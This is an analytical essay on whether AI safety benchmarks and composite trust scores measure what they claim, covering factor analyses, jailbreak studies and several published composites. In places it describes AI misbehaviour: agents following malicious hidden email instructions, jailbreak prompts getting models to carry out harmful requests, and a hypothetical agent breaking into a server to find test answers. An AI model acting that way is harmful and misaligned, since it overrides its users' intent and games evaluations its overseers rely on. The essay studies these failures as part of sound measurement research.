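Stewart and colleagues also tested for differential item functioning between the OpenAI and Anthropic models. Thirteen items favoured one developer when they matched models on the single HarmBench score, but only one did when they matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright items. A second method found 17 such items with the single score and 2 with separate matching.

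An invented example shows how the single score could produce such flags. Suppose one developer's models pass 90 per cent of the copyright items and 75 per cent of the others, while a second developer's models pass 66 and 83 per cent. Both pass about 79 per cent overall. If an analyst matches the models on that total, the copyright items will seem biased against the second developer. If she matches them on the copyright score, the flags will mostly disappear, although the two developers' models still differ just as much. Stewart and colleagues therefore conclude only that the flags depend on which score they use for matching, not that the developers' models behave alike.

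These results apply to HELM Safety's version of HarmBench. The original benchmark uses a different scoring program, and its results might have a different structure. The data include no models newer than about November 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software behind the leaderboard, entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026.

### Benchmarks with the same label

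If HarmBench mixes several behaviours, two benchmarks with the same label could contain different mixtures. Desai and colleagues ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was designed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They then excluded four saturated benchmarks and four whose scores depended heavily on whether a model followed the required answer format. For the remaining 48, they checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly.

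Among benchmarks with the same label, capability benchmarks mostly agreed with each other, while safety benchmarks often did not and had an average correlation 0.29 lower. Many correlations within the groups for refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising harmful text) were close to zero or negative.

An analysis of individual items gave a similar result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted hidden answers in two ways, assuming either that each AI model had a single level for both benchmarks or that it had a separate level for each. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pass had a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail. Separate levels raised this chance by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks with the same label.

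The increase was largest, at 0.062, when one benchmark tested refusal and the other over-refusal. Desai and colleagues' single-level model requires a higher level to help on both benchmarks, so it can't represent refusal and over-refusal as two ends of the same dimension. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who put both on one factor. It shows that the scores shouldn't be added as if they rose together, but it doesn't show that they reflect two separate attributes.

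Random error could also explain some of the weak agreement. Desai and colleagues collected answers at a setting that makes their wording vary from run to run, and did not correct the correlations for unreliability. If two bias benchmarks each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3. Negative correlations are harder to explain this way, because independent random errors weaken a correlation but don't, on average, change its sign.

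### The effect of the scoring format

Desai and colleagues borrowed from the multitrait-multimethod matrix the question of whether two scores agree because they measure the same concept or because they use the same method. The clearest evidence comes from bias benchmarks that score gender and race separately. If these scores measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender scores from different benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Instead, the scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly, by 0.72 on average. A benchmark's gender score therefore reflects how models handle that benchmark's type of question more than it reflects gender bias in general.

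They also predicted the correlation between every pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, written answers that had to match a key, and written answers scored by a language model. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.275 and sharing a concept 0.138. When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a language model and all others, the coefficients became 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

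Format and concept are almost inseparable in the second pair of figures, because every judge-scored benchmark was about refusal and only one refusal benchmark, the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, used another format. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks also share the "no judge" format and correlate strongly with each other, which raises the coefficient for format even if the general capability factor explains the correlation. The best evidence for an effect of format is that the multiple-choice version of SG-Bench ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the other refusal benchmarks, and correlated at about 0.5 with two reasoning benchmarks. One benchmark can't show how large the effect usually is, but researchers could estimate it by putting the same harmful requests to the same AI models in several formats.

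### A bias test that tracks reasoning

The BBQ benchmark tests for social bias with short stories. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell. A model biased toward treating men as stronger will choose John, but an unbiased model that reasons badly may choose him too.

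Desai and colleagues correlated BBQ's accuracy score with scores on the other benchmarks, ignoring the sign of each correlation. The average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with bias benchmarks (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). To check the method, they ran the same test on OR-Bench, which correlated far more strongly with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any group of capability benchmarks. Using the method therefore doesn't lead to every safety benchmark being classified as a test of capability.

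The result for BBQ partly reflects how little the bias benchmarks agree with each other. Even a good measure of bias would correlate weakly with a group of bad ones. And a model that reasons its way to the right answer has still avoided the stereotype. But a developer can't tell from the score whether a new model is less prejudiced or just better at reading comprehension. This limitation matters because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

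Another fairness test, from a collection called DecodingTrust, has the opposite problem. Models use details such as education, race and gender to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and they score worse if their predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of actual inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse fairness score. Desai and colleagues found that this test correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

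Refusals can also distort tests of knowledge. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to estimate how much a model knows about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions, and Desai and colleagues scored every refusal as a wrong answer. A low score can mean that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge but refuses to answer. These are different kinds of safety, because a model that has the knowledge could reveal it if someone found a way around the refusals.

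### Evidence for a single factor

Unlike studies that find several dimensions, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports strong evidence for one in MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second. The paper concludes that AI models refuse different kinds of harmful request through a shared mechanism.

A ratio that large doesn't rule out two factors, however. Suppose half the items of a long test depend on one factor and half on another, the items are otherwise alike, and the factors correlate at 0.785, as the standard and contextual factors in HarmBench do. The ratio of the first two eigenvalues then approaches

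(1 + 0.785)/(1 − 0.785) ≈ 8.3

as the test gets longer. The MultiJail result is therefore compatible with two factors that are about as distinct as those two.

The paper also cites experiments by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal. This is more direct evidence about a common cause than any eigenvalue, because it concerns the process that produces the answers. But it supports a single mechanism for refusing, not a single attribute of safety. MultiJail does not test privacy or bias, and we would expect its items to yield one factor if they all depend on the same tendency to refuse.

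Tests of AI agents give no better support for a general safety factor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 18 models and found a first principal component that explained 48.7 per cent of the variance. Two capability tests fell at one end of this component, and safety on AgentHarm, a test of harmful agent tasks, fell at the other. When the analysis used ranks instead of scores, parallel analysis kept no factors, so the paper draws no conclusion about a latent safety factor. With so few models, the results are also only weak evidence against such a factor.

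The studies give much stronger evidence of a general tendency to refuse than of a general attribute of safety. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models in nearly the same order, and even the separate parts of HarmBench correlate positively. Agreement breaks down when researchers add over-refusal, bias or truthfulness. The three main studies aren't fully independent, since all of them used HarmBench and relied on language models as judges for at least some scores. They also define safety differently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark, while Desai and colleagues classed it as a test of knowledge.

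### Safety as a sum of parts

A defender of safety scores could reply that safety is formative, meaning that it is the sum of its components rather than a single cause behind them. Weak correlations among the components would then be no more of a problem than they are in the Apgar score. Desai and colleagues make this point, saying that weak correlations between safety benchmarks may reflect the nature of the concept rather than poor measurement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly treats safety as emerging from interactions between AI systems, their users and society, rather than as a property of the AI system alone.

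The reply is a good defence of publishing an index that covers refusal, privacy and bias. It also changes what counts as a mistake in building one. If the index is meant to measure strictness, its makers should reverse the OR-Bench-Hard score so that it correlates positively with the other components. If the index is meant to measure good behaviour, they should leave the score as it is, despite the negative correlation, because good behaviour includes answering harmless questions. The correlations are the same in both cases, so the makers have to decide what the index should measure before they look at them.

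A formative index needs a stated list of components and a defence of their weights. Five of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, so refusal gets 62.5 per cent of the nominal weight in a plain average. HarmBench has 100 items about copyright and 56 about chemical and biological harm, so copyright counts for almost twice as much. A model that recites twenty song lyrics loses as many points as one that explains twenty ways to make a poison. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* treats risk as a combination of the probability of a failure and the severity of its consequences. An index built that way would give the poison items far more weight.

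The reply also doesn't explain why two benchmarks of gender bias give conflicting results. Gender bias may itself be a sum of parts, such as stereotyped assumptions about strangers and unfair decisions about job applicants. If so, "gender bias" is too broad a label for either benchmark, and each should be named after the part it tests.

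## What do composite trust and safety scores for AI models measure?

If safety or trustworthiness is a sum of parts, a score for it depends on which parts its makers include, how they scale and weight them, and what they say a given total means. *AgentAudit*'s Composite Trust Score, which was 95.1 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 80.6 for GPT-5, is one of several recent composites for AI models. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Salla, Saravanan and Kota, 2026) proposes a Composite Reliability Score for open-source language models. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) includes a composite safety score in an appendix. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ranks 121 models by an overall score for safety, security and privacy. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages four scores to compare small language models.

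| Composite | Components | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| *AgentAudit*: trust | Ten scores for an agent's planning, memory, tool use, resistance to attack and so on | Weighted mean, capped at 30 after some critical failures |
| Salla and colleagues: reliability | Calibration, robustness, uncertainty | Mean |
| Pal: safety | Four scores from one test of harmful requests | Geometric mean |
| Deniz and colleagues: overall score | Nine areas, including hallucination, privacy, jailbreaks and over-refusal | Mean |
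| Lin and colleagues: trustworthiness | Ethics, privacy, robustness, fairness | Mean |

### Choosing the components

Composites are often built from existing benchmarks, so they inherit any faults in those benchmarks. Pal cites a review by Bean and colleagues (2025), *Measuring What Matters*, as evidence that benchmarks often have validity problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38 per cent based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. A developer who adds one of the other benchmarks to a composite also adopts its creators' own idea of what counts as safe.

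A composite score can omit qualities that most readers would expect from its name. Lin and colleagues used four of the TrustLLM framework's six dimensions, leaving out truthfulness and safety. A model could therefore start giving false answers or dangerous instructions without necessarily getting a lower trustworthiness score.

Salla and colleagues' reliability score leaves out accuracy. Its three components are:

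- **Calibration.** This is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident.
- **Robustness.** This is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when the researchers add typing errors, paraphrase the questions or swap important words for synonyms.
- **Uncertainty.** This is based on the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. The researchers rescale it so that guessing (0.5) scores 0 and perfect separation scores 1.

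Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly, has perfectly calibrated confidence, and does just as well when the questions contain typing errors. If its uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones 90 per cent of the time, its component scores are 1, 1 and 0.8, and its reliability score is 0.93. Salla and colleagues interpret any score of at least 0.8 as high reliability, suitable for deployment with minimal supervision. Few people would want to deploy a model that is wrong 70 per cent of the time, however well calibrated its confidence is.

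*AgentAudit* gives 53 per cent of the weight to planning, memory and the selection, use and correctness of tools, and 8 per cent to security. Competence is a reasonable part of trustworthiness, since Mayer and colleagues include ability among the grounds for trust. But tool correctness, one of the two most heavily weighted components, concerns whether a tool's output is true. If an attacker alters a flight-booking tool so that it shows a fare of 8,000 rupees instead of 5,000, the run loses points for tool correctness even if the model faithfully reports the fare it was shown. This is reasonable in a score for a whole agent, including its tools, but less so in a ranking of language models.

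Components can also overlap. Pal sent twelve models 400 harmful requests each, then sent the same requests inside jailbreak prompts, which are texts designed to get round a model's refusals. The composite combines four results:

1. the share of disguised requests that the model carried out
2. the increase in that share compared with the plain requests
3. the share of replies that were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance
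4. the gap between compliance with requests about cybercrime and with those related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Most models carried out few plain requests, so the share of disguised requests they carried out correlates at 0.996 with the increase over plain requests. Pal warns that the composite therefore counts jailbreak success twice, giving it half the weight instead of a third.

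A model can raise its composite by carrying out more weapons requests, because the score improves as the gap between its cybercrime and weapons rates narrows. DeepSeek-V3 carried out 14.8 per cent of the disguised cybercrime requests and 6.3 per cent of those about weapons, and its composite was about 91 out of 100. If a new version carried out 13.7 per cent of the weapons requests and otherwise behaved the same, it would do worse on the two overlapping components but much better on the gap, and its composite would rise to about 96. Pal presents the composite only as a description of each model's profile, "not as a calibrated metric", and this example shows why it is unsuitable for choosing a model.

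### Scales that depend on the other models

Pal uses min–max normalisation, so on each component the best of the twelve models gets 100 and the worst gets 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on all four components and has a composite of 100, although it carried out 9.4 per cent of the disguised requests. A reader who saw only the composite might think that it had refused them all.

Salla and colleagues' calibration score has a similar problem. It is

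C = 1 − (model's calibration error / largest calibration error among the models tested)

Falcon-7B had the largest error, 0.062. Mistral-8x22B had an error of 0.031, so its calibration score by this formula is 0.50. If the researchers added a model with an error of 0.124, Mistral's calibration score would rise to 0.75 and its composite by 0.08, although Mistral would be unchanged. This kind of score can show which of ten models is best calibrated, but it is a poor basis for a fixed standard of fitness for deployment.

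Deniz and colleagues avoid this problem by putting every test on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, but the same score can still mean different things on different tests. On one privacy test, they correlate a model's judgements with people's and convert the correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1, into a score from 0 to 1. A model whose judgements are unrelated to people's therefore gets 0.5, while a model that knows nothing gets about 0 on a trivia test.

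All nine areas have equal weights, but resistance to jailbreaks influences the ranking far more than handling of unusual text styles, because its scores vary more. Among the 20 highest-ranked models, scores for resisting jailbreaks range from 47.4 to 99.5, while scores for handling unusual text styles range only from 82.4 to 91.6.

### A model that gains from fairness

Lin and colleagues' results show how much a ranking can depend on one component. They tested models after pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its parameters to zero. SparseGPT and Wanda are two methods of choosing those parameters. Unstructured pruning can zero parameters anywhere in the model, while 4:8 pruning zeroes at least four of every eight neighbouring parameters. The table gives results for Gemma-1.1-7B.

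| Score | Original | Unstructured SparseGPT | 4:8 Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 82.19 | 81.12 | 74.87 |
| Privacy | 60.13 | 58.40 | 52.70 |
| Robustness | 68.90 | 63.84 | 63.57 |
| Fairness | 44.73 | 38.43 | 54.50 |
| Overall | 63.99 | 60.45 | 61.41 |

The 4:8 Wanda version is worse than the SparseGPT version on ethics, privacy and robustness, but ranks higher overall because it scores 16.07 points more on fairness. On the other three components together, it averages 4.07 points less. Suppose fairness has a weight of w and the other three share the rest equally. The two versions tie when

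16.07 × w = 4.07 × (1 − w)

which gives a w of 0.202. The 4:8 Wanda version therefore leads if fairness has a weight of 25 per cent, as in the published score, and the SparseGPT version leads if fairness has less than about 20 per cent. Someone who prefers the 4:8 Wanda version on the strength of its overall score needs a reason for choosing 25 per cent over 20.

The fairness gain is also suspicious, because pruning raised the model's fairness score above the original's while making the model worse at everything else. The pattern is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B. After the strictest pruning with Wanda, its fairness score doubled from 36.03 to 72.04, while its ethics score fell from 81.29 to 59.61 and its robustness score fell from 71.62 to 47.27.

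One possible explanation is that some fairness tests can favor models that predict poorly. Lin and colleagues' fairness score includes a disparagement test. In Deniz and colleagues' version of that test, as in the DecodingTrust test, a model predicts people's pay and loses points for differences between groups. A model too damaged to predict pay sensibly might guess almost at random and so appear fair. Scores on each fairness test and the model's accuracy at predicting pay would show whether this happened.

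Another of Lin and colleagues' conclusions doesn't depend on the weights. They compared Qwen2.5-0.5B with a version of the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B compressed to four bits per parameter. The compressed model scored higher on all four components, by between 4.9 and 20.1 points, so it would rank higher with any set of weights. However, this doesn't show that the components measure the qualities they are named after.

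### Changing the weights

Deniz and colleagues tested their ranking by recalculating it for different users. They wrote six sets of weights, or profiles, one of which counts all nine areas equally. The healthcare profile, for instance, emphasises hallucination, privacy and safety. They took the 15 models that scored highest with equal weights and ranked them under each profile.

| Profile | First | Second |
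|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | GPT-5 (81.8) | Gemini 3 (80.6) |
| Healthcare | Claude-4.5 (81.6) | GPT-5 (81.2) |
| Code assistant | GPT-5 (82.2) | Claude-4.5 (79.8) |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 (83.5) | GPT-5 (82.1) |
| Content moderator | GPT-5 (86.0) | Claude-4.5 (85.4) |
| Research | GPT-4o (80.3) | Gemini 3 (78.2) |

Four different models come first, depending on the profile. GPT-4o moves the most, from first for research to fourteenth for coding. Deniz and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. The average tau between profiles was 0.455, so on average about 27 per cent of pairs changed order from one profile to another.

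The researchers chose these profiles themselves, so they also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random. The resulting rankings had an average tau of 0.775 with the equal-weight ranking, so about 11 per cent of pairs of models changed order. Eight models came first at least once, but one of the top four in the equal-weight ranking came first in 82 per cent of the draws. On average, the top five under random weights included 67 per cent of the equal-weight top five.

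The overall score is therefore fairly dependable for separating strong models from weak ones on these tests, but not for choosing among the strongest. The random draws are a severe test because they include many sets of weights that nobody would defend. When nine weights are drawn this way, the largest averages about 31 per cent, nearly three times an equal share. The six profiles better reflect what real buyers might want. They produced more disagreement, partly because they were applied only to the top 15 models, whose scores are close together.

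In Deniz and colleagues' tables, "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Gemini 3" is a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, all of them smaller or faster versions. The appendix identifies them, but someone who sees only the ranking could easily attribute the scores to the companies' largest models. The naming also affects one of the main findings, a 21.7-point fall in privacy from GPT-4o to "GPT-5". This finding compares a full-sized model with a later mini version, so the fall may have more to do with the use of a mini version than with the change of generation.

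### Cut-offs and caps

A cut-off score used to decide whether to deploy a model needs its own evidence. Salla and colleagues divide their reliability scores into three bands: at least 0.8 for deployment with minimal supervision, 0.6 to 0.8 for use with human oversight, and below 0.6 for models unsuited to safety-critical work. They give no data on the results of deploying models from each band. They tested the models on five sets of questions and acknowledge that they did not measure hallucination directly.

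Only Mistral-8x22B reached the top band, with a score of 0.81. Salla and colleagues tried two other sets of weights and report that the order of the best and worst models stayed the same. But with the weights that emphasise robustness, the published component scores give Mistral

0.2 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.79

This is below the cut-off, so the ranking passes their test of stability while the advice about deployment changes.

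Some of the published figures also don't follow from the formulas. Mistral's published calibration score is 0.91, but the formula gives 0.50 from its published calibration error. With 0.50 and the formula's uncertainty score, Mistral's composite would be 0.68, well inside the middle band. Salla and colleagues say they corrected the models' confidence before calculating the scores, but the corrected error they report for Mistral would raise the composite only to about 0.71. At the other end of the table, Falcon-7B's component scores of 0, 0.51 and 0.41 average 0.31, but its published composite is 0.52.

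*AgentAudit* uses a cap to stop good scores on most components from hiding one severe failure. If security, tool faithfulness (whether the model reports tool results accurately) or execution integrity (whether the agent keeps to the expected steps) falls below 30, the total can't exceed 30. If an agent scores 100 on everything except security, its total is 94.4 with a security score of 30, but drops to 30 with a security score of 29.9. A cap is a sensible way to do this, but this one makes the total very sensitive to small errors near the threshold.

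The cap also omits instruction integrity, which is near 0 when an attacker has replaced the user's instructions. If that component alone fell to 0, the total would still be 85.

The cap has a large effect on the published ranking. GPT-5's "trust" score is 14.5 points below Claude Sonnet 5's, mainly because GPT-5 scored exactly 30 on two of the nine tasks, one involving hidden instructions in an email and the other a jailbreak. On the other seven tasks, GPT-5 averages 95.0 and Claude Sonnet 5 averages 95.6. Each model attempted each task only once, so almost all of the gap comes from two runs per model.

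The email result is doubtful for another reason. *AgentAudit* gives most runs a label as well as a score. It labelled GPT-5's email run "safe by incompetence", meaning the model failed to understand the task and so avoided the attack, and scored it 30. It labelled Claude Sonnet 5's run "unsafe compliance", meaning the model understood a malicious instruction and carried it out, and scored it 91. If the labels are right, the worse behaviour got the higher score. But the labels may well be wrong, because two runs on a trip-planning task that contained no attack were also labelled "unsafe compliance", with scores of 90 and 91. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every run, including its own. Repeating the email task several times with human judges would show whether the 61-point gap is real.

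### Harms that the components leave out

Changing the weights in a composite score can't reveal a missing component, so researchers have to look for gaps by comparing the score's components with a list of possible harms.

*Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities and tendencies relevant to the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6 per cent concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2 per cent concerned reliable performance. No questions concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or the autonomous development of AI. A composite score built from those benchmarks could not measure these capabilities, however the benchmarks were weighted.

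None of the five composites has a component for harmful actions that nobody asked an agent to take. Suppose a company asks an agent to improve its score on a programming test, and the agent breaks into another company's server to look for the answers. The agent had no harmful request to refuse. Deniz and colleagues' tests of safety alignment and jailbreaks would not count this behaviour, because they score replies to prompts already identified as harmful. *AgentAudit* comes closer, because its execution integrity score falls when an agent departs from the expected steps. But an unnecessary check of the weather also lowers that score, and the component has the smallest weight of the ten. *AgentAudit* also tests agents in simulated environments with a fixed set of tools, where some kinds of misconduct may be impossible.

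Most available benchmarks are poorly suited to filling this gap. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 81 per cent of the 210 benchmarks tested only risks defined in advance, and 68 per cent used single exchanges with a model. An agent may break into a server after hundreds of steps that each look harmless. The paper recommends more open-ended methods, such as having several agents interact or using language models to generate new tests. These can uncover unexpected behaviour, but their results are harder to combine into a composite because two models may not face the same test.

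### Do the scores predict behaviour in deployment?

A composite score has predictive validity if models with higher scores cause less harm in use. Such a score could be useful even if it left out a great deal. Checking this requires data from deployment. Salla and colleagues do not compare their scores with any such data, and *AgentAudit* describes its weights as defaults that "remain to be calibrated empirically".

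Research on individual tests gives some idea of how well a composite might predict. Pal compared plain harmful requests with disguised ones, which are closer to what a determined attacker would send. The two tests ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the rates were very different. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, carried out 1.8 per cent of the plain requests and 12.6 per cent of the disguised ones. The plain test therefore ranked the models' vulnerability well but was a poor guide to its level, which is needed to apply a fixed cut-off.

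Tests of agents often use a language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were less accurate for them. If two agents' composite scores differ by only a few points, a different simulated customer might reverse their order.

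Some tests have more basic faults. The same paper cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline booking tasks. A composite that includes such a benchmark gives credit for inaction, and changing the benchmark's weight does not correct its scoring.

A company could test directly whether a composite score predicts harmful replies by assigning users at random to one of several models and having reviewers who don't know the models' scores count the harmful replies. Random assignment matters because a model that attracts more vulnerable users may cause more harm even if it behaves better. There would be little reason to calculate the composite unless it predicted the number of harmful replies better than its best single component.

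Such a test would need a very large sample, because serious harm is rare. Suppose one model gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and another in 2. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, reviewers would need to check about 235,000 conversations for each model. Testing whether a composite predicts harm in general would require many more models than these two.

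### One number or several

The case for publishing composites is mainly practical. Deniz and colleagues report scores for 121 models in nine areas, and few buyers will read all 1,089. Without an official summary, a buyer might rely on the brand or on whichever benchmark the seller chose to advertise. A published formula at least lets critics see the weights and propose others. The results with random weights suggest that an overall score is good enough to draw up a shortlist.

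Separate scores are more informative than an overall score for the final choice of a model. Gemma4-31B and Claude-4.5 both have an overall score of 80.0 in Deniz and colleagues' ranking, but Claude-4.5 scores higher for resisting jailbreaks (98.5 against 73.6) and lower for fairness (62.7 against 79.0). A company that offers a chatbot to anonymous users might prefer Claude-4.5, and one that uses a model to summarise job applications might prefer Gemma4-31B.

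Buyers can also set minimum scores, so that a high score in one area can't make up for a low score in another. Of the 20 highest-ranked models, only Gemma4-26B-A4B, which is fifth overall, scores at least 70 in all nine areas. Eight score at least 60 in all nine. Gemma4-31B misses the 70 minimum only on privacy, by 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Because a score of 70 means something different on each test, a buyer would do better to set a separate minimum for each area, based on the harm that a failure would cause.

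A third option is to choose weights for a particular use, as Deniz and colleagues did with their profiles. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* goes further by basing weights on data about harm in a trial benchmark for chatbots that talk to American teenagers about mental health. The researchers took the frequency of each problem from a national survey of young people and its severity from a clinical assessment with four levels. With the help of experts, they gave those levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the most severe problems count ten times as much as mild ones. They multiplied these figures by estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot and how far its replies fell short of good care.

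This gives each number in the formula a stated source, although several are rough estimates. It also makes the result depend on how many people use each chatbot, as well as on how it replies. In conversations about suicide attempts that had caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5 per cent of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of users at 59 per cent and Claude's at 3 per cent. A regulator could use that figure to decide which chatbot to inspect first, but a parent would be badly misled by reading it as a comparison of how safely the two chatbots talk to teenagers.
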